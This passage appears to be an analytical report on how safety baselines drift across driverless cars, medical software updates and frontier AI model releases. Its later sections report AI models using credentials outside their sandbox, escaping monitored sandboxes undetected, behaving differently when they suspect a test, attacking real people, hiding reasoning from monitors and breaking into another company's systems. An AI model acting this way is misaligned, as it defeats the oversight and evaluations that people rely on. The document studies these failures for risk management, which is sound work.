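Crashes accumulate too slowly for crash rates to show quickly whether a new version is less safe. Over 2 million miles, a version as safe as Waymo's fleet so far would have about 1.3 injury crashes, and one twice as dangerous would have about 2.7. Chance could easily hide that difference. The worse version would also still have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so it would pass a "no worse than humans" threshold. Waymo's injury crash rate could rise more than fivefold before it reached the human baseline. A company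 whose fleet is already this much safer than human drivers also needs to compare each version with the one before.

Even an excellent crash rate can hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Passing a stopped bus creates the danger that school bus laws are meant to prevent, but a fleet could do it hundreds of times and keep its 82% reduction in injury crashes, as long as it hit no one.

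Teoh and colleagues also mention that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US transport accidents, has opened an investigation into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in 2026, causing minor injuries. An investigation is not a finding of fault. Waymo's data show 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians overall, with seven crashes where 93 would be expected at the human rate. But the overall figure can't establish whether the car drove properly near a school, and seven crashes are too few to show how Waymo's cars drive around children.

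In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. The Cruise car then dragged the person, probably making the injuries worse, and the company stopped driverless operation that October. Most drivers would know to stop and check where the person was. One such failure should be enough to stop a service, even if its average crash rate is low.

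### When human driving changes

Human crash rates change from year to year. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, the rate rose in Phoenix from 4.42 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2021 to 5.55 in 2024, and fell in San Francisco from 2.72 in 2023 to 2.03 in 2024. A Phoenix fleet with a constant rate of 5 crashed vehicles per million miles would have failed a "no worse than humans" test in 2021 and passed it in 2024.

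If roads and human-driven cars get safer, the baseline has to be updated, or it will exaggerate the safety benefit of driverless cars. Waymo cites insurance research that found 88% fewer property-damage claims than for human-driven vehicles overall, but 86% fewer than for recent models. This implies that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer claims than the overall average, so a baseline that still included older cars after they had left the road would be too easy to beat.

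Updating the baseline can loosen it, because the human average depends on who is still driving. Suppose 80% of miles come from drivers who crash 3 times per million miles and 20% from drivers who crash 8 times, for an average of 4. If three-quarters of the safer group's driving moves to automated cars, the two groups drive equal distances and the human average rises to 5.5. A fleet that only has to match human drivers would then be allowed to crash 38% more often, even though no one drives any worse. If the most dangerous drivers switched first, the baseline would become stricter instead.

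Once most cars are automated, comparing them with human drivers may no longer make sense. The remaining human drivers might be mostly on rural roads or in old cars, and they would have too few crashes to give a precise local crash rate. Their safety would also depend partly on the automated cars around them.

Keeping the original baseline guards against drift here too, but the threshold should also tighten when human driving improves. The original rate would still need to be matched to new streets as the fleet expands. Otherwise, a move from quiet suburbs to a busy city centre would look like a decline in safety. A regulator, not the operator, should approve each adjustment. An absolute cap on deaths and serious injuries would remain usable even if humans no longer drove.

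## Repeated updates to medical software and the gradual loss of performance

The human baseline for driverless cars can drift because people's driving changes. With medical software the product changes too, and each new version is most easily compared with the one before it. Suppose an AI agent passes 95% of its tests, and the standard allows each update to be up to two percentage points worse than the previous version. After ten updates, the pass rate could fall to 75%. Failures would then rise from 5,000 to 25,000 per 100,000 tasks, even though every update met the standard.

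### How small losses add up in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the existing one. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials.

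Regulators try to limit the loss by restricting the size of the margin. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, they typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the existing drug's effect, and they apply a narrower margin if a smaller loss would matter to patients. But if three successive drugs each kept only half of their predecessor's effect, the third would have an eighth of the original effect. The study, which covers registered and published trials, found that the choice of margin doesn't prevent an average loss of effect.

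Patients who don't keep to their assigned treatment make bio-creep more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the two groups look more alike and the chance of accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

Two solutions from medicine also suit software. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original trials against placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* compares several lengths of treatment in a single trial, so that no shortened treatment becomes the reference for an even shorter one.

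Larger tests don't prevent gradual loss of performance. An update that lowers an agent's pass rate from 95% to 94% has about a 28% chance of passing a proper non-inferiority test with a two-point margin and 1,200 test tasks for each version. With 5,000 tasks each, the chance rises to about 71%, because the loss is within the margin and a larger test is more likely to show this. Ten such updates would lower the pass rate to 85%.

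### Which approval policies stop the decline

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated diagnostic software that receives a stream of updates. They judged it on sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease who are flagged) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease who are cleared). An update was acceptable if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

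In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable, but two consecutive updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. A manufacturer could cause such a decline unintentionally, for example by using fewer inputs to make the product cheaper. In a second simulation, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

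The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version and the number of bad approvals, meaning approvals of updates that were unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. These counts are averages for the worst stretch of 15 rounds.

| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
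| Keep the original | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Omitted | Omitted | 15 | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.3 | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limit bad approvals | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| Same, but allow more tests after clear improvements | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

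Comparing each update only with the last approved version let sensitivity fall by about seven points in the simulation of steady decline. Comparing only with the original version prevented that loss but failed in the second simulation. Once the software had improved, the original was so easy to match that the policy approved about 42 updates, many worse than versions already in use. Keeping the original baseline therefore stops an agent from falling far below its starting performance, but doesn't protect later improvements. To protect those, an organisation also has to compare each update with the versions it has approved since.

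The last two policies do this, and they also limit the total chance of error. The first allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds. Testing each proposed update uses part of that allowance, which is restored once the test is more than 15 rounds old. The second increases its allowance whenever an update proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

This caution delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better than the version in use, the two cautious policies averaged about 75% sensitivity over the whole run. Comparing each proposal with the last version averaged 77%, and approving everything averaged 79%. All four policies ended at about 80%.

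The cautious policies also need fairly stable conditions. When the ranking of the versions kept changing, the first of these policies averaged 68.7% sensitivity, lower than the 71.2% from keeping the original version. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles updates in between.

Unchanged software can get worse as patients and medical practice change, so refusing every update isn't safe either. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a policy that uses monitoring data to learn how readily to approve updates. The software may also abstain from a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. If conditions change only gradually, its average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a chosen margin. An agent abstains by passing the case to staff,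 so the guarantee is useful only if staff have time to take those cases.

### Errors from repeated testing

Bio-creep can happen even when every test result is correct. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unacceptable update will pass by chance. If each of 20 unacceptable updates has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 20 tests, which leaves 0.25% for each and keeps the total at or below 5%. This roughly doubles the amount of testing. The refund agent needed about 3,000 tests without a failure to support its 0.1% cap with 95% confidence, and at 99.75% confidence each update needs about 6,000.

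Reusing the same test cases makes the problem worse, because developers can end up fitting the software to them. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reduce this risk in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* by telling the developer only whether an update passed.

Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the test data, and developers choose the next update in light of it. Over ten updates, there are 1,023 combinations of a test and the pass or fail results that could precede it. The standard correction divides the 5% error allowance equally among them, leaving about 0.005% for each test. Few good updates could pass such a strict test with a medical data set of ordinary size. Feng and colleagues therefore transfer an update's share of the 5% to later tests once it passes, and account for the similarity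 between successive versions. In their experiments, this method approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while still controlling the error.

Fresh test cases prevent developers from fitting the software to old ones. But they don't reduce the 64% figure, which already assumes that the tests are independent. An organisation that frequently updates its agent needs both fresh cases and a limit on total error.

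### What the FDA wants specified in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future updates in advance, and the manufacturer can then release them without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

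- A description of the planned changes, limited to a small number that are specific and testable.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including its acceptance criteria.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A manufacturer will probably need a new submission for a significant change outside the plan, a planned update that misses its performance criteria and, in general, any change to the plan itself. If it departs from the plan, it can face seizure of its products or a court order. It therefore can't rewrite the criteria after a bad result and release the update anyway, whereas a team following Microsoft's guidance could.

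The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts. It consists of recommendations, but US law requires the FDA to authorise a plan before a manufacturer uses it. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 28 (16.7%) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

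The rules partly protect against bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If the older device has a plan for updates, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any updates under that plan. However, once the FDA reviews and clears the updated device in a later submission, the updated version can become the reference for the next comparison.

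In China, by contrast, an update that only adds training data counts as major, and needs a new submission, if performance differs significantly from the last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Updates are therefore compared with the same version until the next registration, but finding no significant difference is weak evidence that performance is unchanged. For example, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%, measured on separate sets of 300 cases, would not be statistically significant.

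### An update under an FDA plan

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Fibresolve's second version under a change control plan. The new version could be at most ten points worse than the authorised first version and had to keep sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%.

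On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% (95% CI for the change, −1.2 to +9.1 points) and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0% (−0.5 to +3.7 points). The update was therefore well within the margin, though the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

A ten-point margin is wide. By itself, it would let the false alarm rate among patients without the disease rise from 13.4% to 23.4%, but the fixed limit on specificity caps that rate at 20%. The fixed limit on sensitivity adds almost nothing, because the margin alone prevents sensitivity from falling below 31%, ten points under the original 41%.

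Running both versions on the same patients removes any difference in case mix. But the manufacturer had already used these patients to get the first version authorised, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't a new independent validation. Running both versions on the same set of new patients would still remove any difference in case mix, without reusing the data.

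The second version also needs a measure of lung function, and uses the first version when that measure is missing. This happened for 29 of the 300 patients, so the two versions necessarily gave the same results for them. This makes the versions look more alike than they are, as happens in a drug trial when patients switch treatments. Here it slightly hid an improvement, but it would also have hidden part of the loss if the update had made performance worse.

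### Keeping the safety case current

A safety case written before release describes the system as it was then. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies a need for more research on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. Aviation researchers have gone further with dynamic safety cases, which use measurements taken during operation to check whether the original argument still holds.

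*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects the claims in a safety case to safety performance indicators. Each indicator, such as "no more than two failures in ten operations", has a metric, a threshold and an exposure. If the system misses an indicator's threshold, the connection shows which claim has lost support.

This is meant to detect practical drift, in which people relax one safeguard to work faster, see no accident, and then relax another. One example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. A safeguard should switch off the camera system if the aircraft strays too far, and it works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, and the safeguard fails in four of the next ten operations. The combined success rate is 30 out of 42, or 71%.

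In their risk model, the chance of running off the side of the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is 49% above the approved level but still in the official "low" category. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the risk reaches about 15 times the approved level and exceeds the target, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Comparing the current risk with the originally approved level can detect increases that are too small to change the risk category.

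Denney and Pai also insist that the metric stay the same when someone relaxes a safeguard. The four failures include cases that broke the original rule but not the relaxed one. A company that raises the limit for unreviewed refunds from $50 to $100 should likewise keep counting the refunds that would have broken the $50 rule. Otherwise its violation rate falls simply because the definition of a violation changed.

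The numbers are illustrative, and ten operations are too few for a reliable alarm. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would fail at least four times in about 22% of ten-operation samples, and would exceed the two-failure threshold in about 47%. An indicator this noisy can justify an investigation, but concluding that the system has become less safe would require more evidence.

### Revising an agent's threshold step by step

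The clinic in the earlier example sends insurers 5,000 authorisation requests a year, 100 of them urgent. Its staff make errors on 4% of requests, and the agent is allowed two percentage points more, so the threshold is 6%. The clinic also has an absolute cap of three urgent patients delayed by errors each year. One month, an insurer introduces a new form and the clinic installs an updated version of the agent. The agent's error rate rises to 8%, and the team that runs it asks to raise the threshold to 8%.

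The clinic should list in advance what triggers a review. The list could include a missed indicator threshold, a serious incident, the expiry of the agent's permission, a large change in volume or case mix, and any change to the model, instructions, tools or reviewers. Here the agent has missed its threshold, so staff check all its requests until the review ends.

2. To find out what changed, the clinic tests staff and both versions of the agent on the new form and compares the results with their results on the old form.

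| | Error rate on the old form | Error rate on the new form |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4% | 5% |
| Original version of the agent | 4% | 5% |
| Updated version of the agent | 5% | 8% |

The new form is harder for everyone, which justifies raising the threshold by one point, from 6% to 7%. The other three points of the agent's increase come from the update. The original version meets the new threshold and the updated version doesn't, so the clinic goes back to the original. If the clinic had tested only the updated version, it could have blamed the whole increase on the form and accepted 8%.

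**3. The cap on harm should stay where it is**, because a harder form doesn't make a delay less dangerous. With an error rate of 5%, the original version would delay about five urgent patients a year, so a reviewer has to catch at least 40% of the errors in urgent requests to stay within the cap. Catching 17 of 30 planted errors would support that catch rate with 95% confidence. If urgent requests became more common, the permitted error rate would have to fall.

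**4. The clinic collects enough evidence to loosen the threshold.** If the original version does as well as staff on the new form, the clinic needs about 1,500 graded requests from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the version is within the margin. The clinic also needs to limit the total chance of error across repeated attempts to loosen the threshold. If it expects up to five attempts a year and divides the 5% chance of error equally among them, each attempt needs about 2,400 requests from the agent and as many from staff. Staff keep checking the agent's work until the clinic has this evidence. The clinic can tighten a threshold immediately, because a mistake there mostly wastes staff time, provided that staff do the work at least as well as the agent.

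**5. Different people should request and approve the change.** The team can propose it, but the person responsible for patient safety should approve it. Allowing more than three delayed patients would change how much harm the clinic accepts, so the leaders who set the cap should decide that separately from any request about the agent.

**6. Argue the affected claims again.** The clinic goes through its safety case and checks which claims the change has weakened.

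| Claim | Effect of the change | What the clinic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is no worse than staff | Error rates rose for both | A new comparison on the new form |
| Errors delay at most three urgent patients a year | The agent alone would now exceed this | The reviewer's measured catch rate |
| The test requests resemble real ones | The old tests use the old form | A fresh sample of real requests |
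| The agent can only submit requests and track them | None, unless the new form also lets it cancel them | A check of its permissions |

If the clinic changed only the number in the safety case, the second and third claims would no longer be true, and nobody would have noticed.

### When the original baseline no longer fits the work

One objection to fixed baselines is that they lose their meaning when the work changes. The staff's 4% error rate on the old form is a poor guide to what error rate to expect on the new one, and holding the agent to 4% could force the clinic to reject a version that does the new work as well as anyone can.

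The objection is right about the number, but it doesn't justify using the latest version as the only reference. The clinic can keep the original version as the reference and measure it again on the new work, as it did with the form. The same principle applies to testing all the treatment lengths in one trial.

Sometimes the original version can't do the new work because it lacks a tool or the supplier has withdrawn the model. An organisation should therefore run the old and new versions side by side before it loses access to the old one. If it didn't, it can still compare the new version's performance with that of staff and check it against the absolute cap.

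Linking one baseline to the next also adds uncertainty. If each comparison is accurate to within 1.5 points, a chain of four independent comparisons is accurate only to within about 3 points. After several changes of form, tool and model, the clinic may no longer be able to tell whether the agent is better or worse than the one it first approved, although it can still count how many urgent patients waited because of an error.

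## Frontier AI developers that compare new models with earlier ones

The clinic in the last example controls both its agent and the reference point it compares the agent with. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, often compare a new model with something other companies control. They call the risk a model adds to the reference point marginal risk. The reference point may be the tools people already have, a rival's model or the developer's own last release. A limit on total risk, by contrast, covers all the danger that exists once the model is released, whoever caused it.

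In this invented example, a developer estimates that 6% of people with basic scientific training could complete a dangerous biological task with the new model.

| Reference point | Success rate at the reference point | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 1% | 5 points |
| Developer's last release | 4% | 2 points |
| Rival's current model | 5% | 1 point |

A developer that accepts an increase of two points could release the model under either of the last two comparisons, but not under the first. If it set a limit of 3% on the total, it could not release the model.

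The case for marginal risk is that withholding a model may prevent little harm. If anyone can already use the rival's model, withholding the new one keeps the success rate at 5% instead of 6%, and the public loses any benefit from the new model. No single developer can bring the rate down to 3%, because the rival's model already puts it above that level.

That argument depends on attackers being able to use the rival's model instead. If the rival sells only to vetted laboratories, most attackers still have a success rate of 1%, and a public release of the new model raises it by five percentage points. The rival may also repair its safeguards next month, and the danger would then continue because of the new model.

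A bigger problem is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies are each ready to release a model with a 6% rate. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve almost nothing, even though they could prevent the increase if all five held back. Small increases also add up, as they do with successive updates to medical software. If two rivals take turns releasing models with a rate one percentage point above the other's latest, ten releases raise the rate from 5% to 15%, although each adds only one point to what was already available.

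In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that new safety practices for frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. Judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, can undermine risk management because the model may add very little to a level of risk that nobody decided to accept.

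### What OpenAI's framework allows

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both kinds of limit. It sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Some of these thresholds have a fixed baseline. A model reaches High for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from drifting, but the baseline gets harder to measure as time passes, since a fair test needs participants who work without newer tools.

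OpenAI has a looser rule for versions that it fine-tunes or compresses from a model that has not reached High. These ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This avoids a lot of unnecessary testing, but a series of small increases could go unnoticed if no single one raises suspicion, so occasional full tests of derived models would be sensible.

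The framework's marginal-risk clause applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, after rigorously confirming what the rival did, if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
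- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions prevent a company from using the clause in secret or making its safeguards weaker than the rival's, but the third ties the minimum to the least careful competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%, OpenAI could in principle drop to 60%. The first condition might not prevent this, because attackers who can already use the weaker system gain little from a second one. OpenAI also judges for itself whether that condition is met. The clause has no expiry date and doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves.

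A rival's release can also affect a decision without this clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers four things, including the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The three conditions don't apply to that assessment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. The decision would be easier to check if OpenAI also published what it would have decided if the rival's model had not existed.

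Safeguards cost money, which gives companies a reason to use such clauses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A rival that skips such monitoring can train more cheaply.

### Few developers define acceptable risk

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

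OpenAI's framework defines severe harm fairly precisely, as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but does not say what probability would be low enough. The trial safety case for a fictional robotics company did specify a probability, 1 in 10,000 over three months.

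Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that the whole industry could weaken its standards together. Some developers had already made commitments weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear justification. A stated tolerance would let anyone see such changes by comparing the old figure with the new one. The scores reflect only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

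California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, but a company that lowers its safeguards under a clause in that framework may not have violated anything.

### When a model reaches an absolute threshold

In May 2026, OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it found that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused work on the model and announced that it was rewriting the framework. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed that the model reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

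The fixed threshold was useful here because it led to a pause based on what Astra could do, however small a step it was from the previous model. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The timing of the rewrite is awkward because OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was revising the rules with a model already at or near the threshold. The rewrite may well make the rules stricter, but outsiders can judge that only if OpenAI publishes the old and new requirements side by side and states what each would have meant for Astra.

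### One result, several reference models

How much safer a new model appears depends on which model it is compared with, as Anthropic's latest release shows. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions for approved users. Anthropic tested whether it would exceed its permissions in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

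| Comparison | What the 3.1% looks like |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (39%) | A reduction of 92% |
| Opus 5.5 (3.3%) | Almost no change |
| An invented absolute cap of 1% | Three times too high |

All three descriptions are accurate. The first is evidence that Anthropic has largely fixed a serious fault in its Mythos models, but it doesn't show that the remaining rate is acceptable. A model that misbehaved in 20% of scenarios would also have halved the old rate, yet it would misbehave six times as often as Opus 5.5. A developer should therefore compare a new model with the best of its recent models as well as with the one it replaces.

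The small difference from Opus 5.5 is probably due to chance. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios on each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend from 1.7 points better to 1.3 points worse. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.2 points would take about 120,000 scenarios per model, while a few dozen would be enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Mythos 5.

The test gave the model unusually easy opportunities to break out of its limits, so the 3.1% rate doesn't predict how often it will do so in real tasks. Nobody outside the company knows how often real work offers similar opportunities. If one task in 1,000 does, and the model behaves as it did in the test, it would misbehave in 31 of every million tasks. The rate also counts a glance at a harmless file the same as the use of an administrator's password. It is still useful evidence that the behaviour hasn't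 disappeared, so an organisation that uses the model should restrict its permissions itself.

Heavier use could also cancel out the improvement. Mythos 5.2's rate is about one-thirteenth of Mythos 5's, so if customers gave it 13 times as many similar tasks, the number of incidents would be about the same.

The same model looks worse than its predecessors in a different sandbox test. The UK's AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

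This test measured ability and Anthropic's measured inclination, so the two results don't conflict. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped the weakest one unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 15% of the time would have nearly the same overall rate. Comparing only attempts is right for someone worried about what happens if the refusals fail, while comparing all runs gives a better picture of how the model responded to the instruction.

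Anthropic's wider assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, also builds on earlier assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls it an update "as a delta", or a change from the previous assessment. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Reporting only changes avoids repeating work that still applies, but the developer has to check that the earlier assessment holds for the new model, and the earlier tests may have become less informative.

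### Models that suspect a test

Comparing two models assumes that the test affects both in the same way. This assumption fails if one model more often detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

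A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In Anthropic's audits, investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it had done so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes behaviour, in either direction.

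The measured rate of misbehaviour is a mixture:

*measured rate = (share of scenarios with suspicion × rate when suspicious) + (share without suspicion × rate when unsuspicious)*

Suppose that the audit shares also applied to the sandbox test, and that a model never misbehaved when it suspected a test.

| Model | Measured rate | Share with suspicion | Rate when unsuspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% | 5.2% |
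| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% | 5.4% |

Mythos 5.2 now looks slightly worse than Opus 5.5 instead of slightly better. The sandbox test differed from the audits, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that a modest difference in suspicion can reverse a close comparison.

Suspicion of a test would have to be far more common to explain the improvement since Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved in 39% of the scenarios it took to be real, and in none of the others, it would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to score 3.1%. Anthropic's figure of 43% is far below that, while AISI's 96% is above it. Anthropic's figure seems the better guide because it counts only suspicion that affected a choice, so much of the improvement is probably real. Experts had already disagreed about earlier models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious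 Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they noticed the test.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

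A pass is therefore weak evidence if the model suspected a test, but a failure counts either way. An organisation that runs 300 tests without a failure would normally claim a failure rate below 1%. If it discards the 43% in which the model was suspicious, the remaining 171 support an upper limit of about 1.7%. If it has to discard 96%, the remaining 12 support a limit of only about 22%.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test to the model. For models that deliberately underperform in tests, OpenAI's framework calls for either a method that overcomes the underperformance or a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities. The same caution would suit tests of misbehaviour. In the example above,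 a developer would compare the threshold with Mythos 5.2's 5.4% rather than its 3.1%.

### Why real use may not settle the question

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, because a model in real use has fewer cues that it is being tested. But they show only the behaviour that monitors detect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

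One such property is that models write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up when the reasoning was very long. AISI gave no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

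A less safe model can look safer than its predecessor if the monitor catches a smaller share of its incidents. For example, if an older model causes 40 incidents in a million tasks and the monitor catches 85% of them, the developer counts 34. If a newer model causes 60 and the monitor catches 55%, the developer counts only 33.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 60 |
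| Incidents caught | 34 | 33 |
| Incidents missed | 6 | 27 |

The company would record one fewer incident even though the actual number had risen by half. It should plant incidents to measure the monitor's catch rate again for each new model, as an organisation should for human reviewers.

### OpenAI's safety cases and release reviews

OpenAI has begun to require a structured argument for safety as well as test results. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing a framework for them.

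OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Reviews make sense at these points because role risk changes at each one, even if the model stays the same. A research model works in a sealed environment, a model that staff use may be able to change the company's code, and a public model also faces millions of users, some of them hostile.

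The one clear absolute limit in the November post is that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This limit wouldn't loosen if a rival were slower, but it covers only the time after someone gives the order. The monitoring that OpenAI described in August aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For comparison, Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

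A safety case also can't derive a threshold from a shutdown time, because a shutdown time doesn't specify how much harm is tolerable. It must also cover models that are more capable than expected. According to Constantin, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI admitted in August that its existing monitoring had not been running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

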